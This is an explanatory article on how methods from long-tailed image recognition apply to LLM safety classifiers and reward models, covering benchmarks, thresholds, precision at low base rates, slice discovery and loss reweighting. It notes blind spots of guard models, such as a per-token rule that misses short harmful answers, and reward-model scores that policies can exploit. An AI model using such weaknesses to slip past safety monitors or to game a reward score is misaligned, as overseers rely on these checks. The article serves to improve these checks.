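# Lessons from long-tailed recognition for training reward models and safety classifiers

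## Long-tailed data, reward models and safety classifiers

Long-tailed recognition is the branch of computer vision that trains classifiers on data in which a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have only a handful each. The common classes are called the head and the rare ones the long tail. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way do badly on the tail, and researchers have developed several remedies.

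Developers build safety classifiers and reward models around large language models. A safety classifier, also known as a guard model, labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or not. A reward model gives a response a numerical score meant to track how highly people would rate it. Both learn from data in which some kinds of input are plentiful and others scarce, and errors on the scarce kinds can be the more serious ones.

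The term "long tail" comes from commerce. Chris Anderson's book *The Long Tail* popularised it for the many niche products whose combined sales can rival those of the few bestsellers (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024, *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*). Similarly, each rare class is small, but together rare classes make up a large part of what a classifier has to learn.

### The vision benchmarks

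For years the problem was easy to miss in the standard image collections, because their curators gathered roughly equal numbers of pictures for each class. The imbalance ratio, which is the number of training images in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest, is only 1.78 for the 2012 edition of ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) compares this with a ratio of 435 for its own collection of photographs, which amateur naturalists upload and identify. Its classes are less even because some species are more abundant than others and easier to photograph. The paper's best network was more accurate on species with more training images, although its accuracy still varied widely among species with similar numbers of images.

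Three benchmarks have since become standard. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao et al., 2019) introduced two of them, ImageNet-LT (objects) and Places-LT (scenes), which are subsets of existing datasets sampled so that class sizes follow a steep Pareto distribution. The third, iNaturalist 2018, is a later edition of the species photographs and is naturally long-tailed.

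| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 | 5 | 996 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 3 |

The training sets are imbalanced, but the test sets (last column) have the same number of images for every class, so an error on a rare beetle counts as much as an error on a common duck.

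Results on ImageNet-LT show why researchers test this way. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained without any correction for imbalance reached 44.4% accuracy on the balanced test set. Accuracy was 65.9% on classes with more than 100 training images, 37.5% on classes with 20 to 100, and 7.7% on classes with fewer than 20. That last group has 136 of the 1,000 classes but only 1,643 of the 115,846 training images, or 1.4%, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (Sharma, Yu and colleagues, 2020).

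If the test images had the same class proportions as the training images, the three accuracies would average about 59%, which looks much better. Failing on every image from the 136 rarest classes would then lower overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. On the balanced test set, the same failure lowers it by one point, which is still easy to overlook, so papers in this field report accuracy for each of the three groups as well as the overall figure.

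Newer systems have made the gap much smaller. *CUE* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started from CLIP, a network pretrained on a huge number of captioned pictures, and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters with a correction for class frequency. It reached 80.3% accuracy on the common classes of ImageNet-LT and 73.0% on the rarest, a gap of 7 points, compared with 58 for Kang and colleagues.

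Pre-training seems to account for much of this result. On a smaller benchmark with 100 classes, a network trained from scratch with a similar frequency correction reached 61.3% accuracy on common classes and 24.1% on rare ones, while a CLIP-based network with the correction reached 84.6% and 74.3%. Presumably many of the benchmark's rare classes were not rare in the captioned pictures used to train CLIP. Guard models and reward models usually start from a pre-trained network too.

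### Features, logits and priors

A classifying network has two parts. Most of its layers turn the input $x$ into a list of numbers, the features $f(x)$. The final layer then computes one raw score for each class from those features:

$$z_y = w_y \cdot f(x) + b_y$$

where $w_y$ and $b_y$ are the weights and the offset for class $y$. The raw score $z_y$ is the logit of that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

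$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual training loss, softmax cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41, and if the third is correct, it is 2.41. Training adjusts both parts of the network to lower the average loss over all examples, so the largest class in ImageNet-LT contributes 256 times as many terms to that average as the smallest.

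Two more quantities describe the data. The class prior $P(y)$ is the share of all examples that belong to class $y$. The class-conditional distribution $P(x \mid y)$ describes what the inputs of class $y$ look like and how often each kind occurs within it. Bayes' rule ties them together:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

So a network that fits its training data well learns the prior as well as the appearance of each class. Suppose a photograph is 100 times as probable under the smallest class in ImageNet-LT as under the largest. The prior favours the largest class by 256 to 1, so the odds are still 2.56 to 1 in its favour. A perfectly trained network would therefore choose the largest class, which is the better guess if future photographs come in the training proportions, but the worse one on a balanced test set. Vision researchers usually aim for a low balanced error, which is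 the average of the classes' error rates with each class counting equally. They try to lower it by changing how often each class appears in training, how much each error counts, how the logits are adjusted or how the final layer is trained.

Correcting for the prior in this way assumes, as Zhang, Shang and colleagues state, that $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same between training and use. The beetles can become more or less common as long as they still look the same.

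### How a safety classifier produces a score

As *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes, chatbot operators usually run one or more guards on each user prompt before it reaches the main language model. If a guard classifies the prompt as unsafe, the system blocks the request or issues a warning. Other guards check the model's responses before the user sees them.

The simplest guard is built like an image classifier. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, computes features of the text, applies a linear final layer and a softmax, and uses the probability of the class "unsafe" as its score. It refuses prompts that score 0.43 or higher, and sends a prompt to review if no class gets a clear majority of the probability. The developers chose these cut-offs on held-out data to balance missed unsafe prompts against false alarms on harmless ones.

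Many guards are language models, following the example of Meta's Llama Guard. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general language model, on examples in a fixed format. Each example contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and a description of the expected answer. The answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" comes a list of the violated categories.

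A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The operator can therefore look past the word that comes out and read the numbers behind it. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write the score as a softmax over just two of the logits for the first token:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

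and flag the input if this reaches a threshold. With a logit of 2.0 for "safe" and 1.5 for "unsafe" the score is 0.38. Their system offers preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and only the lowest of these would catch such an input. A guard of this sort is still a classifier with features and a final layer. Its classes just happen to be two words.

Some recent guards score every token of a response so that an operator can cut it off midway. The operator then needs a rule for turning those scores into one verdict. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that the obvious rule, which requires a long run of high scores, does well on benchmarks whose harmful responses are long but can never catch a harmful answer of a few words. These misses barely lower the overall benchmark score because such answers are rare in most test sets. This is the same problem as in ImageNet-LT, except that nobody had defined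 "short harmful answer" as a class.

The data behind Llama Guard are long-tailed. Of the 13,997 labelled prompts, 7,228 were safe. Among the rest, 3,915 fell under criminal planning, 1,750 under violence and hate, 566 under controlled substances, 283 under sexual content, 166 under guns and illegal weapons, and 89 under suicide and self-harm. The largest harm category is 44 times the size of the smallest. Inan and colleagues set aside a quarter of the data for testing, which would have left about 67 self-harm prompts for training.

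The labels "safe" and "unsafe", however, are almost evenly matched in this collection, so balancing them would not help with self-harm. They are far from even in live traffic. Chu and colleagues built their Taiwanese dataset with 7.18% unsafe prompts to resemble real conversations. The number of examples in a category also doesn't fully determine how well a classifier does on it. On prompts, Llama Guard did worst on sexual content and noticeably better on self-harm, which had a third as many examples.

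### How a reward model learns and what its score is for

A reward model learns from comparisons. As Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, set it out, each training example has a prompt $x$, two candidate responses and a label for the one that the judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another AI model. The reward model itself is typically a pre-trained language model whose final layer yields a single number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. (From here on $y$ is a response, where in the vision formulas it was a class.)

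To get from numbers to preferences, developers mostly use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the judge's actual choice:

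$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{preferred}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big)$$

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and if the preferred response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change the model.

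The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change the loss, so a score means little except in comparison with other scores for the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute measurement. The labels can also be unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

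After training, the reward model scores new responses one at a time, and developers use the scores to influence the responses of a second model, the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers can also leave the policy's parameters unchanged, have it write several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. A reward model can also be used indirectly, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where a small reward model labels which of two responses is better in the training data for a larger model. In all of these methods, a response that the reward model overrates gets picked or reinforced because of the error.

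The tail is less obvious in a reward model's training data. Some kinds of prompts can be rare, such as those in a language or technical field that few annotators know, and so can some kinds of flaws, such as a single false step in a fluent proof. But there is no rare class like those in ImageNet-LT, and no skewed class prior to correct, because every training pair has one preferred and one rejected response.

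Reward models and safety classifiers both have to handle rare cases that matter, a problem vision researchers have studied for years. Their methods may not work as well here, because they were developed for known classes with known example counts, and for photographs of subjects, such as animals, that don't change their appearance to evade the classifier.

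## Deciding what is rare and which errors count

Every method for long-tailed data lowers some average of errors, so a developer first has to choose the average. Vision researchers mostly choose balanced error. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, define it for $L$ classes as

$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{y=1}^{L} P(\text{model picks a wrong class} \mid y)$$

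where each term is the error rate on the examples of one class. They show that the best prediction under balanced error is the class with the highest $P(x \mid y)$, whatever the class priors are.

### The price of a miss

A guard that only separates harmful from harmless inputs has two error rates. Its miss rate is $1-R$, where recall, $R$, is the share of harmful inputs it flags. Its false positive rate, $F$, is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Its balanced error is the average of the two rates.

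If 1% of 100,000 messages are harmful, one extra miss raises the miss rate by 1/1,000, while one extra false alarm raises the false positive rate by 1/99,000. Balanced error therefore weights one miss as heavily as 99 false alarms. In general the ratio is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the share of harmful inputs, so at 0.1% it is 999. Ordinary error, the share of all inputs that the guard gets wrong, weights both mistakes equally at any $p$.

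This can change which guard looks better. Suppose one guard has 95% recall and flags 5% of harmless messages, for a balanced error of 5%. Another has 80% recall and flags 0.5%, for a balanced error of 10.25%. On the 100,000 messages, the first guard catches 150 more harmful ones but raises 4,455 more false alarms, or about 30 false alarms per extra catch. An operator who would accept only ten per extra catch should use the second guard, although its balanced error is about twice as high.

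Counting one missed harmful message as equal to 99 false alarms probably gives too little weight to a missed request for help with nerve gas and far too much to a missed mild insult. The ratio also rises as harmful traffic gets rarer, even though each harmful message does as much damage as before. This matters little on a benchmark of animal photographs, where no mistake does more harm than another.

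### Targets for safety classifiers

Operators often care about precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, $R$ = 95% and $F$ = 1%, precision is about 9%, even though balanced error is only 3%. In a million messages, the guard catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also flags 9,990 harmless ones.

For half of all flags to be correct, recall $R$ must be at least $(1-p)/p$ times the false-positive rate $F$, where $p$ is the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent crime, gives this ratio as 99 at a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a guard with 95% recall would meet this condition only if it flagged no more than about one in a thousand harmless messages.

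Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases overstate the precision a classifier would have where harm is rare. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The company ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study. On a balanced English test set, the detector for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access) had a precision of 95.7%. If only 1% of messages were harmful, its precision would be about 18% with the same recall and false positive rate. Tuzhykov reports a cautious lower bound of 8.3%, which allows for the small sample.

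Because $p$ varies between platforms, some developers instead fix the false positive rate and report recall. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared their classifier with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted with the same safety policy. On user requests, Iris and DeepSeek had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 88.8% and 88.5% respectively. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The scores of reasoning models tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also removes many correct flags.

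*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal within a single fine-tuned safety classifier. Letting the model reason before its verdict raised its accuracy but lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning tends to make a model more confident even when it is wrong. In one example, the probability that a Llama model, not fine-tuned for the task, assigned to a safe input being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

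A fixed limit on the false positive rate can still be too high. If 1% of requests were harmful, Iris's result at the 5% limit would mean that about 14% of flagged requests were harmful.

Another common target is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and random scores give an area of about $p$. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama Guard to detect harmful responses, which made up 3.56% of their test set. Its AUPRC was 0.885 when given both the prompt and the response, but 0.052 when given only the prompt, barely above the 0.036 expected from random scores.

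AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. Many papers recommend AUPRC instead for imbalanced data, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that imbalance alone doesn't justify this. AUROC treats every ranking mistake alike, whereas AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. AUPRC therefore suits an operator who can review only the highest-scoring inputs.

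Selecting models by AUPRC can also hurt groups in which harmful inputs are rarest. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly picked the change that most improved overall AUPRC. The 5% group benefited most, and in the more realistic version of the simulation, ranking within the 1% group got worse. On real datasets, they saw this bias where the groups' rates differed widely, and mixed results elsewhere. A developer who selects guards by AUPRC could therefore neglect a language with little harmful traffic.

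Expected cost gives each kind of error an explicit weight. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 5 on misses. False positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of only 2, because they considered occasional false alarms there acceptable.

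Balanced error weights the miss rate and the false positive rate equally, so when 1% of traffic is harmful, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. With weights of 50 for a miss and 5 for an ordinary false alarm, one miss counts as much as 10 ordinary false alarms. These weights are also a judgement, but colleagues can see and debate them. If the weights change, an operator can often adjust the threshold without retraining.

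### Four kinds of rarity

Vision methods that correct for class frequency need to know how many examples each class has, but in safety data, what is rare may not be a class.

| What is rare | Example | Do label counts show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A label | Harmful responses among mostly harmless ones | Yes |
| A slice within a label | Self-harm among unsafe prompts, or a language with few examples | Only if the slice has its own label |
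| An attribute that misleads the model | Harmless questions that use the vocabulary of hacking | No |
| A group of people | Annotators whose preferences differ from the majority's | No |

How rare the harmful class is depends on what the developer chooses to label. Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven language models. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. The imbalance ratio is therefore about 1.1 for a guard that classifies prompts and 26 for one that classifies responses.

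Slices are harder to see. A count of "safe" and "unsafe" labels would not reveal the shortage of self-harm prompts in the Llama Guard data. Giving each harm category its own label solves part of the problem, but harmless examples usually have no category, so a shortage of harmless conversations about drugs would stay hidden. An overall target can also hide weak slices. At the threshold where Iris caught 78.6% of all harmful requests, it caught 61.1% of those about chemical weapons.

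A misleading attribute usually accompanies a label but doesn't determine it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened. Attack vocabulary is generally a good clue to harmful intent, but not for people asking these questions. Counting harmful and harmless prompts would not reveal this problem, because it lies in the unusual combination of attack vocabulary and a harmless label.

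Differences between people matter most for reward models, whose preference pairs have no rare label. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the longer of two answers and 10% prefer the shorter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices by scoring the longer answer about 2.2 points higher. A policy trained on that score will learn to write long answers for everyone. Both groups saw the same answers, so a developer can find the smaller group only by recording who made each choice. Giving that group's choices more weight would change whose preferences count rather than correct the model's mistakes.

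Judgements of harm vary between people too. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, two annotators labelled the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. The AI judge that labelled the full collection marked 163 of these pairs and agreed more often with the first annotator. Two people can't represent a whole group, but the choice of judge affects how rare harm appears.

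### Imbalance within classes

Vision researchers have studied a similar problem under the name of generalised long-tail learning, which deals with rare attributes inside classes as well as rare classes. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, introduced it. They divide what determines an image into the features that define its class, $z_c$, and attributes that can vary, $z_a$, such as colour or background:

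$$P(y \mid z_c, z_a) = \frac{P(z_c \mid y)}{P(z_c)} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(z_a \mid y, z_c)}{P(z_a \mid z_c)}}_{\text{attribute bias}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class bias}}$$

Corrections for class frequency remove the last factor, the class prior. The middle factor is above 1 when an attribute is more common in class $y$ than in other classes with similar defining features. For example, tractors often appear in fields, so a network may mistake a harvester in a field for a tractor.

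Common classes can suffer as well. *Class and Attribute-Aware Logit Adjustment for Generalized Long-Tail Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Yang) gives the example of a network that mistakes dark doves for crows because most doves in its training data are white. This can happen even if doves outnumber crows. A full correction would also have to multiply by the ratio of $P(x \mid y)$ in deployment to $P(x \mid y)$ in training, which nobody can calculate directly because the deployment distribution is unknown.

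Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of attributes by building a training set with 114 images for each of 1,000 classes. They sorted each class's images into six clusters by appearance and tested equally on all six. An ordinary network reached 57.0% accuracy on the two most common clusters of each class and 28.1% on the two rarest, with 41.7% overall. Overall accuracy was 41.6% after retraining the final layer on balanced classes and 41.3% with balanced softmax, a training loss that corrects for class frequency. These methods had nothing to correct because the classes were already equal in size. A large accuracy gap between common and rare clusters can therefore remain after a developer has balanced the labels.

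The paper's own method reached 45.9%. It assumes that an image probably has rare attributes if the network has low confidence in the correct class. It builds a second training set in which four-fifths of the images come from the least confident fifth of each class, then trains the network to give the images of a class similar features in both sets. Randomly distorting the training images, without regard to rarity, did slightly better at 46.3%, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on identifying rare attributes.

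Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They measured how much rebalancing the final classifier improved accuracy on the worst-served group:

- by 11.9 points where class imbalance was the main problem
- by 8.1 points where an attribute misled the model
- by nothing where attributes were merely rare
- by −0.4 points where the training data lacked some attributes entirely

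Most of the datasets with misleading attributes also had imbalanced classes, which may explain the gain on them. Balancing the data during feature learning raised accuracy by 1.1 points where attributes were rare.

### Finding slices that nobody has named

Developers can't count a slice until they know it exists, so they use slice discovery algorithms to search for candidates. *Domino* (2022) defines the task as finding subgroups that an expert would recognise and on which the model does worse than on other inputs by a chosen margin. The search needs held-out data because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly and so leave few errors there to group. The algorithm typically converts each input into a list of numbers that represents its content, then clusters similar inputs while taking the model's errors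 into account. A person then describes what the inputs in each cluster have in common.

People who look at a group of a model's errors often misdescribe the weak spot behind them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of images on which an object detector did badly and asked them to describe each weak spot. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description and counted it as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below the average for that object. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for groups from the Domino algorithm, 49% for groups from the PlaneSpot algorithm, and 35% for random groups of errors.

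Clusters that looked coherent were no more reliable. A description that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in an algorithm's cluster was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the algorithms' clusters overall. The three people who saw each cluster all gave matching descriptions for only a quarter of the clusters. The algorithms look for errors, so they may gather the few snowy stop signs that the detector missed and leave out the many that it found. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats a discovered slice as a hypothesis for the developer to test by collecting all the examples that fit the description. Without that test, the developer may pay for more pictures of snow that the model doesn't need.

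Slices chosen by common sense can be wrong too. Tuzhykov thought language might matter and tested Tuteliq Detect in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Recall was 88.6% in English and at least 92.6% in every other group. It varied more with the speaker's role. The service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from third parties about ongoing harm, although Tuzhykov sent these reports without the setting the service offers for them. Tuzhykov could find this gap because each test case was labelled with the speaker's role.

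Developers who don't know the slices can still choose the trained model with the best accuracy on its worst class. When Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model without group labels on six datasets, this method gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. But models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, so an operator who protects a neglected group may have to accept more false alarms.

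## Resampling and reweighting, from the start or late in training

Developers can make rare classes count for more by drawing examples from those classes more often (resampling) or multiplying the losses on those examples by a larger number (reweighting). Both methods take a few lines of code, but neither is reliable when used from the start of training.

### Drawing rare examples more often

Kang and colleagues write the common sampling rules as one formula. If class $j$ has $n_j$ training examples, the probability that the next example comes from it is

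$$p_j = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}$$

Setting $q = 1$ makes every example equally likely to be drawn, as in ordinary training, while $q = 0$ makes every class equally likely. Square-root sampling, $q = 1/2$, lies in between. The largest class in ImageNet-LT has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5, so the largest is drawn 256 times as often as the smallest at $q = 1$, 16 times as often at $q = 1/2$, and equally often at $q = 0$.

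Progressive balancing slides from ordinary to equal sampling as training goes on. At epoch $t$ out of $T$ (an epoch is one pass through the data, or the same number of draws) the probability is

$$p_j(t) = \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right) p_j^{\,q=1} + \frac{t}{T}\, p_j^{\,q=0}$$

Halfway through training on ImageNet-LT, the largest class still comes up about 12 times as often as the smallest.

Kang and colleagues trained the same network for 90 epochs under each rule, with these accuracies on the balanced test set:

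| Sampling | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($q=1$) | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Square-root ($q=1/2$) | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% | 46.8% |
| Equal classes ($q=0$) | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Progressive | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |

Equal sampling did worse than square-root sampling in all three groups, even on the rarest classes, which it favours most. This is likely because it repeats the rare images too often. It draws about 116 images per class per epoch, so the network trains on each image in a five-image class about 23 times per epoch and 2,100 times over the whole run, compared with about eight times over the whole run for each image in the largest class. A network can memorise five images long before 2,100 repetitions, and further repetitions then do little to help it recognise other images of that class.

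Developers can also balance the classes by discarding examples from the common ones. This avoids repeating examples, but cutting every class in ImageNet-LT to five images would leave only 5,000 of the dataset's 115,846 images.

### Giving rare examples larger weights

Reweighting leaves the sampling alone and changes the average that training lowers:

$$\text{weighted loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_{y_i} \cdot \text{loss}(x_i, y_i)$$

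The traditional choice is inverse-frequency weights, $\omega_y \propto 1/n_y$. On average, these push the network in the same direction as equal sampling, because multiplying an example's loss by 256 has the same total effect as drawing it 256 times. But the steps are much less even, which can make training unstable. In batches of 512 images from ImageNet-LT, an image from a class with five images appears about once in 45 batches, and its loss is then weighted 256 times as heavily as that of an image from the largest class.

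Many developers soften the weights by using $1/\sqrt{n_y}$, which reduces the factor of 256 to 16. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) looked for a more principled compromise in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*. They reasoned that the thousandth picture of a duck adds less information than the tenth, because it probably resembles an earlier one.

They imagine that a class has room for $N$ distinct examples, and that each new example either falls entirely inside the part already covered or adds one full unit to it. If the first $n-1$ examples cover an expected volume of $E_{n-1}$, the next one is redundant with probability $E_{n-1}/N$. Therefore

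$$E_n = 1 + \frac{N-1}{N}\,E_{n-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Each class gets a weight proportional to $1/E_n$, where $E_n$ is its effective number of examples. With $\beta = 0.999$, which corresponds to $N = 1{,}000$, a class of 5,000 examples has an effective number of 993, and a class of 10 has 9.96. The rare class therefore gets about 100 times the weight of the common one, compared with 500 times under inverse-frequency weighting. Setting $\beta = 0$ makes all weights equal, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency.

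In principle, $N$ should differ between classes, since some are more varied than others. Cui and colleagues had no good way to estimate it for each class, so they used one value for the whole dataset. In practice, $\beta$ therefore sets the strength of the weighting, and a class with many near-copies gets the same weight as a varied class of the same size.

Focal loss uses the difficulty of each example instead of the size of its class. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for detectors that check a dense grid of locations in a picture, nearly all of which contain only background. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, the loss is

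$$\text{focal loss} = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

Suppose a detector assigns 99% probability to the correct answer at each of 10,000 background locations, but only 10% for each of 10 objects. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the background contributes a total loss of about 100 and the objects about 23, so the easy cases dominate. With $\gamma = 2$, the background contributes about 0.01 and the objects about 19.

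Focal loss weights examples by difficulty and needs no class counts, which makes it attractive when nobody knows what is rare. But mislabelled examples also look difficult, and Cui and colleagues point out that weighting by difficulty can concentrate training on them.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, compared these schemes on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. These are accuracies on a balanced test set, averaged over three runs:

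| Weights | Imbalance ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.51% | 41.62% | 36.78% |
| Inverse frequency | 47.66% | 38.19% | 25.25% |
| Inverse square root | 47.85% | 42.45% | 35.69% |
| Effective number | 48.11% | 43.34% | 39.05% |
| Focal loss | 48.71% | 42.13% | 38.22% |

Inverse-frequency weights improved results by two points at a ratio of 50 but worsened them by more than eleven at a ratio of 200, where they are most needed. The softer schemes mostly gained one to three points, but even those gains are unreliable. In an earlier experiment at a ratio of 100, Cao, Wei and colleagues found that effective-number weights raised the error on CIFAR-100 from 61.68% to 66.01% (*Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, 2019). Wang and colleagues tuned each scheme or used its inventors' recommended settings, and differences in tuning may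 explain the disagreement.

### Why weights wear off

Besides causing instability, large weights may stop having an effect if training goes on long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each from CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart to CIFAR-100. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks classified as dogs, but by the end no clear relation remained.

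Changing the weights by a factor of tens of thousands also affected the labels of individual test pictures about as little as changing the random seed. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks with the same weighting but different random seeds. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine runs.

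The explanation starts from the fact that a large network can classify every training example correctly. After that, it can keep lowering its loss just by making its logits larger. Let $m$ be the margin of an example, meaning the correct logit minus the highest other logit. With two classes and a large $m$, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiply it by a weight $w$ and it becomes

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

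A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin. That is a large change when typical margins are around 5, but only about 1% once they have grown to 500. In the limit, the few examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss, and the boundary settles where the gap between the classes is widest, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

Earlier work had proved this only for linear models. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in several kinds of deep network, and in BERT, an early language model that they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The pattern persisted when they flipped 5% of the labels, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels too. When they removed many pictures of one animal and weighted the remaining ones up to compensate, the networks still favoured the animal with more pictures. Discarding examples, unlike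 reweighting them, changed the final predictions, since it changes which examples lie near the boundary.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) supplied much of the missing theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They proved that, for linear models on data that a straight boundary can separate, weights affect how quickly training reaches the final boundary but don't change the boundary itself. Their bound on the distance from that boundary shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, so halving its value at 1,000 steps takes a million steps. Weights can therefore affect the model long into training. Training reaches the final boundary sooner if the larger weights go to examples near it.

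### When weights keep their effect

The argument holds only if the network fits all its training data and then keeps training. If either condition fails, the loss weights still have some effect.

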